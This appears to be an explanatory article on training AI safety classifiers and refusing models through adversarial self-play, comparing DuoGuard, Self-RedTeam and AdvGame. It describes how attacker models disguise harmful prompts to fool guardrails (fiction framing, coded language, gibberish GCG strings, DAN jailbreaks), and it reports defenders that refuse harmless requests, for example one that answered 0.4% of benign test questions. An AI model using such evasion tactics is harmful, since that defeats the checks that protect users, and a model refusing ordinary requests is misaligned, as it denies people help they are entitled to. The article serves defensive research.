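# How classifiers trained by self-play handle inputs their training adversary never produced

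## How a classifier is trained by self-play

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, is a model that reads a text and estimates how harmful it is. Companies that run chatbots use one to screen what users send or what the chatbot writes back. It is separate from the model that answers the user, and usually far smaller, because it has to run on every message. Engineers usually train it on a fixed collection of texts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless.

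Training by self-play adds a second model, the attacker, which writes inputs meant to make the classifier err. The classifier learns from the inputs that worked, the attacker then learns to fool the improved classifier, and the cycle repeats for several rounds. In use, the classifier receives attacks that the attacker never wrote and, far more often, requests for help with things like code, homework or a sore knee from users who aren't trying to fool it. Training against one attacker may or may not prepare it for these inputs.

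### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier outputs a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. DuoGuard, for example, is a small open classifier that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Illinois and the company VirtueAI trained by self-play. According to its model card, it gives each input twelve scores between 0 and 1, one per category of harm (violent crimes, hate, privacy and so on). If the highest score is above a threshold such as 0.5, the input counts as unsafe. The card's sample prompt is "How to kill a python process?", a programmer's question about stopping a program. If the word "kill" pushes even one score above the threshold, the question counts as unsafe, however low the other eleven scores are.

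Blocking that question would be over-blocking. Letting through a request for bomb-making instructions would be under-blocking. Each error has a rate, and each rate is conditional on what the input really is:

- false-negative rate (under-blocking) = the share of harmful inputs that the classifier lets through
- false-positive rate (over-blocking) = the share of harmless inputs that the classifier blocks

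*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same two targets as shares to maximize. Its guardrail should reject as many inputs as possible from a harmful distribution and pass as many as possible from a harmless one. These rates don't depend on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are harmful, but they depend heavily on which harmful and harmless inputs are chosen for testing. A classifier therefore has a separate false-negative rate for each source of harmful inputs, such as crude requests or requests dressed up as fiction.

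Lowering the threshold makes a classifier block more text, both safe and unsafe, so under-blocking falls and over-blocking rises. Raising it does the reverse. Some classifiers catch more unsafe text than others but also block more benign text, so Artificial Analysis's guardrail leaderboard, made in partnership with NVIDIA, reports both the share of unsafe text caught and the share of safe text allowed.

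### One round of training

*DuoGuard* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) aims to train a classifier that works in French, German and Spanish as well as English, despite the shortage of open safety data in languages other than English. The defender is a Qwen2.5 language model with half a billion parameters, whose last layer was changed so that it classifies text instead of writing it. The attacker, called the generator, is an "uncensored" Llama model with eight billion parameters, because a model that declines to write harmful prompts would not work as an attacker.

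Both models start from seed data of about two million labelled examples, 81% of them in English, taken from more than thirty public datasets. Much of this data is unrelated to attacks. Deng and colleagues took 150,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large log of real conversations with chatbots, to represent everyday use, and added medical and legal questions as examples of harmless text with many alarming words. They also removed some of the harmful examples that relied on words like "kill" and "suicide", so that the classifier would not simply learn to flag those words.

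At the start of each round, the generator rewrites each seed prompt as eight new prompts in the target language. It has separate instructions for harmful and harmless seeds, but in both cases it must write prompts in the same domain and tone that are "nuanced, subtle, and open to interpretation". The generator therefore searches for harmful prompts that the classifier passes as well as harmless ones that it blocks.

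Each new prompt inherits the label of its seed, but that label may be wrong. For example, a harmful seed can become harmless when translated into German. An untuned copy of the generator therefore rates every new prompt for harm from 1 to 5. Rewrites of harmless seeds are kept if they score 2 or less, and rewrites of harmful seeds are kept if they score 3 or more. The filter also removes prompts whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters, and any output in which the generator refused. No human checks the labels at this stage.

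The current classifier then labels the remaining prompts. Deng and colleagues add only the ones it gets wrong to the training data, with the seed's label as the correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the generator turned a garbled English insult into two German ones, one garbled and one fluent, and only the garbled one went into the training set. They then retrain the classifier from scratch on the enlarged data, which they found keeps training stable.

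The generator is trained last, by preference optimisation, a method that takes pairs of a language model's own outputs and makes the preferred output in each pair more probable relative to the other. The preferred prompt is one that fooled the classifier and whose harm rating still matches the seed's. The other is normally a prompt that also matches the seed's rating but that the classifier got right. If there is no such prompt, one that fooled the classifier only because its meaning had drifted can be used instead. This step skips seeds for which no prompt fooled the classifier. A penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the generator keeps it from changing too much.

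The formula behind the pairs is short. Let p(y | x̃) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y of a rewritten prompt x̃. The generator's reward is

−log p(y | x̃),

which is near zero when the classifier is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. The classifier trains to make the same quantity small. That opposition is what makes the procedure a game, and Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of it converges to an equilibrium.

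The generator learns from prompts that fooled the classifier before its latest retraining, so it is always one version behind the classifier. In each round, generating the prompts takes about 48 hours, retraining the classifier takes 10 and updating the generator takes 16, on hardware at the level of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The paper reports results up to the second round, so the classifier has been trained against only a few versions of the generator.

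Other teams arrange the round differently. *FORK* (2026) alternates four updates of an attacker with four of a guardrail. In DARWIN, the guardrail continues from its previous state instead of starting over. It also trains on the undisguised originals, at equal weight, so that it doesn't get worse at classifying plain inputs. Qi and colleagues keep the attacker's last attempt even when every attempt failed, whereas DuoGuard keeps only successful attempts.

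### DuoGuard's results

The paper scores classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the blocked inputs were really harmful, and how many of the harmful inputs the classifier blocked. Averaged over six public test sets, DuoGuard reaches 74.9 in English, 71.9 in French, 72.7 in Spanish and 71.9 in German. (A second table in the paper prints 73.9 for German, but the six German scores average 71.9.) Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta with sixteen times as many parameters, gets 63.4 in English and 61.3 in German. The English scores, set by set, are less uniform than the averages suggest:

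| Test set (English) | DuoGuard, 0.5B | Llama Guard 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |

DuoGuard loses on XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution, and on OpenAI's moderation set. On XSafety, even the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 beats it, 62.3 to 48.5. Two of its wins are on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, whose training portions are in the seed data. Deng and colleagues removed overlaps with the test data, so those two scores measure performance on new examples, but from familiar sources. DuoGuard's largest lead by far is on RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity set that is not among the listed seed sources.

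The classifier averages 63.3 when trained on the seed data alone. Adding the selected prompts from one round raises the average to 70.8, while adding everything the generator wrote, including prompts the classifier already got right, raises it only to 64.1. The gain therefore comes mostly from selecting prompts and hardly at all from the volume of data. Part of it may come from the added non-English data, since the seed data was four-fifths English, the first round's synthetic data was only 13% English, and scores in Spanish and German rose a great deal. The poor result with unselected prompts counts against that explanation, though the mix of languages may have differed between the two sets.

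F1 also doesn't show how many errors are false positives and how many are false negatives. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless inputs, a classifier that catches 90 of the harmful inputs and wrongly blocks 40 of the harmless ones has an F1 of 78.3. So does a classifier that catches 65 and wrongly blocks 1. Users would not tolerate the first classifier's false positives. DuoGuard's paper doesn't report separate false-negative and false-positive rates, or any results on live traffic.

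### Self-play, strict and loose, and its ancestors

In strict self-play, one model plays both attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called Self-RedTeam. A single language model first rewrites a seed prompt as attacker, then answers its own rewrite as defender under a different instruction. A separate classifier, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender earns reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns reward when the defender fails. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmless, because a defender that met only harmful prompts could succeed by refusing everything.

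DuoGuard is self-play only in the broad sense that two models train against each other. The models share no weights, and the attacker is sixteen times the size of the defender. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, the two players share weights, so every update to one also changes the other.

Self-play has long been used to train programs for draughts, backgammon and Go, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without training on human games. Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, train a generator that makes fake images against a classifier that tells fakes from real ones. People usually keep the generator and discard the classifier, whereas a guardrail team does the opposite. Adversarial training made image classifiers more robust by adding deliberately distorted pictures to their training data. Prompts are harder to work with than games or images. In safety training, a fallible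 model decides which side won, whereas in Go the rules do. Rewriting a harmful prompt can also make it harmless, while a distortion too faint to see doesn't change what a picture shows, which is why DuoGuard needs its rating step.

Self-RedTeam also differs from DuoGuard in what it trains, and this second difference matters more for interpreting the evidence. Its defender is the language model that talks to the user, which learns to refuse, rather than a classifier. Much of the self-play literature takes this approach. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a paper on guardrails in production, notes that methods such as SEAS update the protected model but not the guardrail. Qi and colleagues argue for a separate guardrail because safety training can make the answering model less useful, and because a trained guardrail can protect other models too. Self-RedTeam's results partly support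 the first concern. After training, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, fell from 24.7% to 21.4%, although the three Qwen models in the same comparison held steady or improved.

Findings about models that refuse harmful requests apply only partly to classifiers. If a language model doesn't recognize a disguised prompt but still gives a harmless answer, the defense has worked, whereas a classifier that screens only the prompt fails as soon as it misses one. A classifier also has a threshold that its operator can adjust after training, which a refusing model lacks. And classifiers are usually much smaller, so they may be unable to draw distinctions that a large model draws easily. But both learn from whatever attacks the attacker happened to find, so findings about attackers, such as that they tend to repeat themselves, should transfer fairly well,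 though error rates should not.

### Three sources of inputs, and the gap between them

The attacker's distribution is the set of inputs the attacker produces during training and how often it produces each one. In DuoGuard, every input is a single prompt that rewrites a seed and is close to it in length, so the distribution cannot include a conversation that turns harmful only at the fifth message.

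Held-out attacks are of a type, or from a source, not used in training, such as human testers or an attacker that another team trained.

Ordinary traffic, meaning what real users send, is nearly all harmless, and none of it is meant to fool the classifier. The small harmful remainder can therefore be easy to overlook. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail that keeps learning after release but adapts only when an input looks unusual, so harmful content that resembles normal use may never reach its training data.

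The gap between training and use is then two differences, with the threshold held fixed throughout:

- gap in under-blocking = false-negative rate on held-out attacks − false-negative rate on the attacker's harmful inputs
- gap in over-blocking = false-positive rate on ordinary traffic − false-positive rate on the harmless training inputs

If a classifier misses 5% of its attacker's harmful prompts and 20% of the held-out ones, the gap in under-blocking is 15 percentage points. A classifier with a gap of zero could still be bad, because it could miss the same large share of both.

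The over-blocking gap can be negative. In a scheme like DuoGuard's, the harmless training inputs include prompts that were added because the classifier had wrongly blocked them, and few users write prompts that are so easy to mistake for harmful ones. If a classifier blocks 10% of its harmless training inputs and 3% of ordinary harmless requests, the gap is −7 points, but on a service with a million harmless requests a day, it would still block 30,000 of them.

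## What the training game guarantees

When an attacker can no longer find an input that its defender gets wrong, someone else might still find one. Two theorems in the self-play literature bear on this possibility, one for Self-RedTeam's language model, which defends by refusing, and one for DuoGuard's classifier. Both depend on conditions that real training doesn't meet, and the Self-RedTeam theorem allows for a defender that refuses every request.

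### The objective and its equilibrium

In the game that Liu and colleagues analyse, the attacker writes a prompt x, the defender writes an answer y, and a judge gives the pair a reward r(x, y) between −1 and 1. A harmful answer earns −1. A safe answer earns 0 or more, and a bare refusal earns exactly 0. The defender tries to make the average reward as high as possible, and the attacker tries to make it as low as possible:

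min over attackers, max over defenders: E[r(x, y)]

Here E is the average over the attacker's prompts and the defender's answers. This is a minimax objective, and the game is zero-sum because every gain for one player is an equal loss for the other.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can do better by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are at equilibrium when each chooses rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, since nobody can beat such an opponent on average. A game can have many equilibria, and the definition doesn't cover how the players come to use these strategies.

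Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to every possible prompt earns at least 0, which means that the judge counts it as safe. This includes prompts that the attacker never sends, so the theorem applies to held-out attacks too. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the defender gives a harmful answer to some prompt x₀.
2. The attacker could then send x₀ every time, which would bring the average reward down to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker has nothing to gain from a change, so the average must already be −1.
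3. But the defender could refuse everything, which would raise the average to 0. At an equilibrium the defender has nothing to gain from a change either, so no such prompt x₀ can exist.

The proof assumes the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually pick their answers partly at random. For a defender that does this, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. A defender could answer some prompt harmfully one time in ten and earn 0.5 for a safe answer the other nine times. Its average would be 0.35, which the theorem allows.

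### DuoGuard's convergence theorem

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, the conference version of the DuoGuard paper, go a step further and try to prove that training reaches an equilibrium. Their objective is

min over classifiers, max over generators: E[−log p(y | x̃)] − β · KL(generator ‖ reference)

where x̃ is again a rewritten prompt and y its correct label. The first term is the generator's average reward, which the classifier tries to make small. The second is the penalty for moving away from the reference version: KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator has moved, and β sets how much this costs.

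An equilibrium exists by von Neumann's minimax theorem, because the objective is convex in the classifier's probabilities and concave in the generator's. Deng and colleagues then work out each player's best reply to the other:

- The generator takes the reference version's probability for each prompt, multiplies it by p(y | x̃) to the power −1/β, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
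- The classifier gives each text a score equal to the share of the time that the generator writes this text from a harmful seed.

With β = 1, a prompt's weight grows by a factor of 10 if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 10%, and by a factor of about 1.1 if that probability is 90%. The generator therefore moves strongly towards prompts that fool the classifier. With β = 100, the two factors are 1.023 and 1.001, so the generator hardly moves.

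With a suitable β, these best replies provably bring both players closer to the equilibrium by at least a fixed factor every two steps. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible texts and that all seeds are equally likely. It also assumes that the classifier gives every label at least some minimum probability, and that the generator does the same for every possible text.

Deng and colleagues note that their convergence proof holds for a large enough β, but they don't work out how large. Their conditions imply that β must be greater than 8N, where N is the number of possible texts, because the minimum probability of a text can't exceed 1/N and, with two labels, the minimum for a label can't exceed 1/2. For ten-word prompts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, N is 10⁴⁰, and a β of that size keeps the generator practically identical to its reference version. So the theorem proves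 convergence for an attacker that barely adapts. Training may well converge with a much smaller β, but showing that would need a different proof.

The training also differs from the procedure in the proof, where the classifier learns from everything the current generator writes. The actual classifier learns from the seed data and from its own mistakes in every round so far.

Even at the equilibrium, the classifier's scores are right only if the labels are right and it can score each text independently of the others. A network with half a billion parameters can't score texts independently, because any change to its weights affects its scores on many texts.

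The proof for Self-RedTeam doesn't transfer to classifiers. Its third step needs a strategy that is acceptable on every input, such as refusal for a language model. If blocking harmless inputs and allowing harmful ones both count as errors, a classifier has no such strategy, since blocking everything is wrong on every harmless input. If only allowing harmful inputs counts as an error, blocking everything is a perfect strategy, so the guarantee wouldn't show that the classifier can tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

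### From the theorem to a trained model

Self-RedTeam's theorem has three premises: that training has reached an equilibrium, that the attacker could send any prompt, and that the judge is right.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove convergence. They stop training after 200 steps, by which time the defender gives harmless answers to nearly all of its attacker's prompts. This doesn't establish an equilibrium. Their 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still fails on 37.2% of the harmful attack prompts in WildJailbreak, down from 74.2% before training, even though the same dataset supplied the training seeds. At a true equilibrium, an attacker able to send those prompts would already have switched to them.

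*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) argues that Self-RedTeam's shared weights make a false equilibrium more likely. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe answer more probable and the attack less probable in the same weights. When an attack succeeds, training reinforces it while suppressing the weakness it exploited. The two roles can then settle into a standstill in which the attacker no longer looks for the worst prompts. The paper proposes giving each role its own small set of added weights.

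The premise about the attacker's reach fails more clearly. In step 2 of the proof, the attacker switches to sending x₀ every time. A real attacker rewrites the seed it receives, is rewarded for keeping the seed's intent, and is penalised for moving away from its starting version. For an attacker that always sends one particular prompt, the penalty is β · log(1/q), where q is the probability that the starting version writes that prompt. A string of 20 random tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so log(1/q) is about 230. With Self-RedTeam's β of 0.01, the penalty for always sending such a string is 2.3. In the idealised game, turning a refusal into a harmful answer gains the attacker only 1, so always sending the string would lower its total reward even if it worked every time.

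Results from AdvGame, a system in which the attacker and the defender are separate language models, fit this reasoning. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested its defenders against two attacks, PAIR and GCG. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a readable prompt, while GCG searches for a string of characters, often gibberish, that makes the model comply. On the original Llama 3.1 8B, the attacks were about equally successful, at 42.5% for PAIR and 42.8% for GCG. After training, PAIR succeeded 9.1% of the time and GCG 24.4%. AdvGame's attacker is penalized for leaving readable language, and Paulus and colleagues aimed to defend only against readable attacks. But GCG also uses the target's internal weights, so the attacker's limited range may not fully explain the difference.

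### The judge

The theorem guarantees safety only as the judge measures it. If Self-RedTeam's judge, WildGuard, misclassifies some kind of harmful answer as safe, the defender can give answers of that kind without penalty, and the theorem still holds. DuoGuard depends in the same way on the model that rates its generated prompts.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B once with WildGuard as the judge and once with Qwen3Guard, a newer guard model. These are the averages over three runs:

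| Test | Judge: WildGuard | Judge: Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, WildGuardTest | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| Attacks that succeed, HarmBench | 16.1% | 14.2% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 96.0% | 94.9% |

Of the eleven safety scores in the full comparison, eight improve with Qwen3Guard, one stays the same, and the two for harmless prompts get worse. The changes are small, but they suggest that the choice of judge affects both how safe and how cautious the defender becomes.

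Liu and colleagues use this experiment to argue that the defender isn't just exploiting the quirks of its judge. If it were, a model trained with Qwen3Guard should do worse when WildGuard scores it, but it does better. They add that the model also improves on tests that use other judges or come with their own labels. This is good evidence that the defender hasn't just learned to exploit one judge, but it can't rule out mistakes the judges share, which are likely enough among models trained on similar data.

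Paulus and colleagues found that changing how the judge works had a much larger effect than changing which model it is. AdvGame's judge normally compares two answers and picks the better one. In a second version, it scored each answer alone, and the higher score won. On Qwen2.5 7B, this change raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 8.5% to 30.8% and of HarmBench attacks from 4.7% to 14.1%. Yet the reward curves during training looked better for the judge that scored answers singly. Each curve came from its own run's judge, so the higher curve probably reflected a judge that gave high rewards more easily.

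### A defender that refuses everything

Even if all three premises held, the theorem would guarantee only that the model's answers avoid harm. Every answer would earn at least 0, but a refusal earns exactly 0, so a model that refuses even a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe, would meet this standard.

La Malfa and colleagues show that a defender that always refuses can be part of an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, on which no answer earns more than a refusal. The defender then has no reason to answer, and the attacker can't gain by changing its prompts because the defender earns 0 on any prompt it refuses.

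The same game has an equilibrium with an ideal defender, or oracle, which gives the best safe answer to every prompt. Here too the attacker sends only malicious prompts, because the oracle would earn more than 0 on any other prompt. The oracle and the defender that always refuses differ only on harmless prompts. The attacker sends none, so both defenders earn 0, and the reward doesn't favour the oracle even though it is more useful.

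This result depends on the attacker staying close to malicious prompts. La Malfa and colleagues prove that small departures change the defender's best possible average reward only slightly, by at most 0.1 if the attacker moves 5% of its probability to other prompts. But once helpful answers to some of those other prompts are rewarded, and the defender can tell these prompts apart from the rest, always refusing is no longer its best strategy.

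Self-RedTeam addresses this with harmless seeds. Suppose the defender gains 1 if its response is harmless and loses 1 if it isn't, then gains or loses another 1 depending on whether it was right to refuse or to answer. A correct refusal and a correct answer each earn 2. Refusing a harmless prompt earns 0, because the defender gains 1 for doing no harm and loses 1 for refusing needlessly. Over an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that always refuses therefore averages 1, while one that gets everything right averages 2. La Malfa and colleagues leave the seeds out of their model, so their equilibrium doesn't carry over directly to this version of the game.

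However, the harmless seeds make the theorem harder to apply. Liu and colleagues try to accommodate them by making it a rule of the game that the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts and the defender must not refuse them. They conclude that the theorem still applies unchanged. But step 3 of the proof uses a defender that refuses everything, which the new rules forbid. Replacing it with a defender that refuses exactly the harmful prompts and answers all others safely would repair the proof only if we assume that the model can become such a defender, which is what the training is supposed to achieve.

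In practice, Self-RedTeam's defenders still answer most harmless prompts. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answers 96.9% of those in WildJailbreak, compared with 99.2% before training. But other results show that adversarial training can lead a model to refuse many harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues also tested LLM-LAT, an adversarial training method that doesn't use self-play. It made Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly safe, but the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. In a version of Self-RedTeam without private reasoning before each move, the same Llama model answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 93.6% for the full method. The full method also includes extra training on ordinary instructions, so the private reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

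### AdvGame: separate models and different goals

Paulus and colleagues think harmless seeds are necessary but the game also needs to change. They object to sharing weights between the attacker and defender because they think a model that can write harmful attacks under one instruction is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Shared weights can also produce an attacker that refuses to attack.

AdvGame rejects the zero-sum reward because it makes the attacker's task too easy. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender fails, so it can collect reward by making the defender produce gibberish, without finding any weakness that matters for safety. AdvGame therefore gives the attacker its own goal. The attacker wins on a harmful seed when the defender complies, and on a harmless seed when the defender deflects, giving safe, related information instead of what the user asked for. Gibberish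 no longer counts as a win, because the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

Training works as follows:

1. The attacker rewrites a seed as two different prompts.
2. The defender writes two answers to each prompt.
3. For each prompt, the judge picks the better answer, meaning the more helpful one for a harmless seed and the better deflection for a harmful one. The defender learns to prefer it.
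4. The judge compares the two prompts, each with the defender's better answer, and picks the one that served the attacker's goal better. The attacker learns to prefer that prompt. A prompt that has lost the seed's meaning can't beat one that has kept it.

The prompts and answers come from copies of the models whose weights are running averages over recent steps, which makes training steadier than using the latest weights. The results below compare the original models, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame in percentages. On the attack measures, lower is better.

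| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | with Self-RedTeam | with AdvGame | Llama 3.1 8B | with Self-RedTeam | with AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks: HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Attacks: WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Attacks: DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Attacks: WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| Harmless answered: WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
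| Harmless answered: XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| General knowledge: MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Helpfulness: Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame resists most of these attacks far better than Self-RedTeam, and it keeps or improves the models' general abilities on the two tests at the bottom. But on Llama it does worse than Self-RedTeam against DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet, and it makes the model refuse three in ten of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues call the overall loss of compliance slight, which is fair for Qwen but understates Llama's refusals of harmless prompts.

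The comparison with Self-RedTeam calls for some caution. Paulus and colleagues used the published Qwen model but trained the Llama version themselves with the published code. Their Llama version scores 72.8% on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, while Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for theirs. The two groups use different judges, and their training runs may also have differed.

It is also unclear how much of AdvGame's advantage comes from the new game. One variant has separate models and the new goals but learns from numerical scores, as Self-RedTeam does. On Qwen, 14.9% of HarmBench attacks and 22.3% of WildJailbreak attacks succeed against it. That is better than Self-RedTeam's 16.8% and 41.1%, but far from the full system's 4.7% and 8.5%. Removing one part at a time from the full system gives these success rates:

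| Version of AdvGame (Qwen2.5 7B) | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores answers singly | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No running averages | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

An attacker that improves during training makes AdvGame safer, especially on WildJailbreak. But the judge, which provides a better training signal, and the running averages, which make learning steadier, contribute more on all three tests.

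Paulus and colleagues show that AdvGame has a single equilibrium if each model can choose its output for every input separately. The defender's part of that equilibrium doesn't depend on the attacker, because the best answer to a prompt is the same however often the attacker sends it. The choice of attacker matters in practice because a real model can't learn each prompt separately. It generalises from a sample of prompts, and the attacker determines what is in that sample.

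### Four kinds of input

To see how this can go wrong for a classifier, suppose there are four kinds of input. A harmful request can be plain, such as a direct question about how to make a bomb, or disguised, such as the same question inside a story about a chemistry teacher. A harmless request can be plain, such as a question about baking bread, or look disguised, such as a role-play in which the user asks a wizard for a riddle.

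Now suppose that the attacker disguises every harmful seed, and that all the harmless training examples are plain. Training then contains only two of the four kinds. Two simple rules fit it:

| Input | In training? | Rule: block what is harmful | Rule: block what is disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful | yes | blocks | blocks |
| Plain harmful | no | blocks | passes (error) |
| Plain harmless | yes | passes | passes |
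| Disguised harmless | no | passes | blocks (error) |

Both rules are perfect in training. Outside it, the rule about disguise passes every plain harmful request and blocks every innocent role-play.

Both rules get the same training reward, because the reward depends only on the training inputs, their labels and the classifier's decisions, and the two rules give identical decisions on those inputs. More rounds don't help as long as the attacker keeps producing the same two kinds of input. Reaching an equilibrium doesn't help either, because this attacker has no move that would expose the wrong rule. Which rule the classifier learns then depends on other things, such as which one is easier for the network to represent or closer to what it learned before.

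The rule about disguise made no errors in training, but its error rates in use depend on the traffic. Suppose 1,000 requests comprise 900 plain harmless, 60 disguised harmless, 30 plain harmful and 10 disguised harmful. The rule blocks the disguised requests and passes the plain ones. It therefore blocks 60 of the 960 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 6.25%, and passes 30 of the 40 harmful ones, a false-negative rate of 75%.

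If the two missing kinds, plain harmful and disguised harmless inputs, together make up 5% of the training data, the wrong rule errs on that 5% and training starts to favour the right one. Self-RedTeam goes much further. It divides its prompts equally among plain harmful seeds, harmful seeds that the attacker rewrites, plain harmless seeds, and harmless seeds that the attacker rewrites. The example therefore doesn't describe Self-RedTeam or any other system that covers all four kinds well.

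A classifier can also learn the wrong rule when some other feature happens to go along with harm in the training data. If the attacker disguises harmful seeds as fiction and harmless ones as technical questions, "block fiction" fits the data as well as "block what is harmful", even though all four kinds of prompt are present. This is more likely when the attacker repeats a few tricks. Rewriting can also change whether a prompt is harmful, and training on the old label then rewards the wrong rule.

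Liu and colleagues' experiments with models trained to refuse harmful requests show that a model can score well in training and still often fail against attacks. They trained one defender on a fixed set of attacks and another by self-play. In training, the fixed-attack defender quickly became almost perfectly harmless and scored higher than the self-play defender on refusing and answering when it should. The two were scored on different prompts, so these results don't show which was safer. When both had the same extra training on ordinary instructions, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on fixed attacks failed on 50.5% of WildJailbreak's attacks, and the self-play model failed on 37.2%.

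## How the attacker's range narrows and how it can be widened

After self-play, Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter defender still failed on more than a third of WildJailbreak's attacks. This may be partly because its attacker rarely wrote anything like them. An attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to find every weakness, because it earns just as much by exploiting one repeatedly.

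### Why attackers repeat themselves

Suppose an attacker has two tactics, which succeed 60% and 50% of the time, and starts by using them equally often. If each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, the even mix averages 0.55, while the first tactic alone averages 0.60. Training therefore favours the first tactic, even though the second fools the defender half the time and a real user might well try it.

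A penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this narrowing but may not prevent it. In the idealised case, the best strategy multiplies each tactic's starting probability by exp(s/β), where s is the tactic's success rate and β is the strength of the penalty. If two tactics start out equally likely and their success rates differ by 0.1, the attacker would use the better one 2.7 times as often as the other with β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often with Self-RedTeam's β of 0.01. Real training stops long before it reaches this optimum, but it shifts the attacker in the same direction.

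A defender that keeps learning makes the attacker change tactics, because once the defender resists one tactic, another earns more reward. But the defender may forget the first tactic while it learns to resist the second, and then the attacker can switch back and the cycle can repeat. How likely this is depends on what the defender trains on. DuoGuard trains its classifier afresh each round on all the mistakes collected so far, so old attacks stay in its training data, but Liu and colleagues train Self-RedTeam on each seed prompt only once.

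Seed prompts also limit the attacker, which has to preserve their meaning, and DuoGuard's generator writes only in its target languages. If no seed is about forged prescriptions and Polish isn't a target language, the attacker will probably never write a Polish prompt about forged prescriptions, even if one would easily get past the defender.

### Self-RedTeam's diversity experiment

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam's attacker with one trained against a defender whose weights never changed, to test whether a defender that keeps learning keeps the attacker's range wide. They measured diversity in two ways. Self-BLEU measures how much the attacks share short word sequences, so a low score means varied wording. The second measure uses SBERT, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Attacks are more diverse by this measure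 when their lists are less alike on average.

The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse by the SBERT measure. The other attacker's diversity fell steadily during training. Towards the end, it turned quite different seeds into requests about disinformation or social media campaigns, and its rewrites kept the seed's harm label much less often.

Most of the 17.8% seems to reflect this decline. The self-play attacker was only 4.1% more diverse than an untrained one, scoring 0.866 against 0.832. If the two comparisons use the same scale, the attacker trained against a fixed defender would score about 0.74, well below the untrained attacker. Self-play therefore seems mainly to prevent a loss of diversity and to add only a little.

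Liu and colleagues also checked whether the attacks used different tactics or just different words. They took about 250 attacks from each attacker, written from the same seeds, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o assign each one to one of 35 tactics from a published list. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic, surrounding the request with detailed context, in 214 of 248 attacks, or 86.3%. The self-play attacker spread its attacks more evenly:

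| Main tactic | Share of self-play attacks |
|---|---|
| Playing down the request | 29.8% |
| Adding detailed context | 27.6% |
| Implying the harm without stating it | 24.4% |
| Giving a moral justification | 10.7% |
| Using coded language | 6.7% |

One measure of this spread is the effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p and p is each tactic's share. An attacker that used four tactics equally often would score 4. The self-play attacker scores 4.6 and the other attacker scores 1.9. On harmless seeds the difference is smaller, about 4.9 against 3.3.

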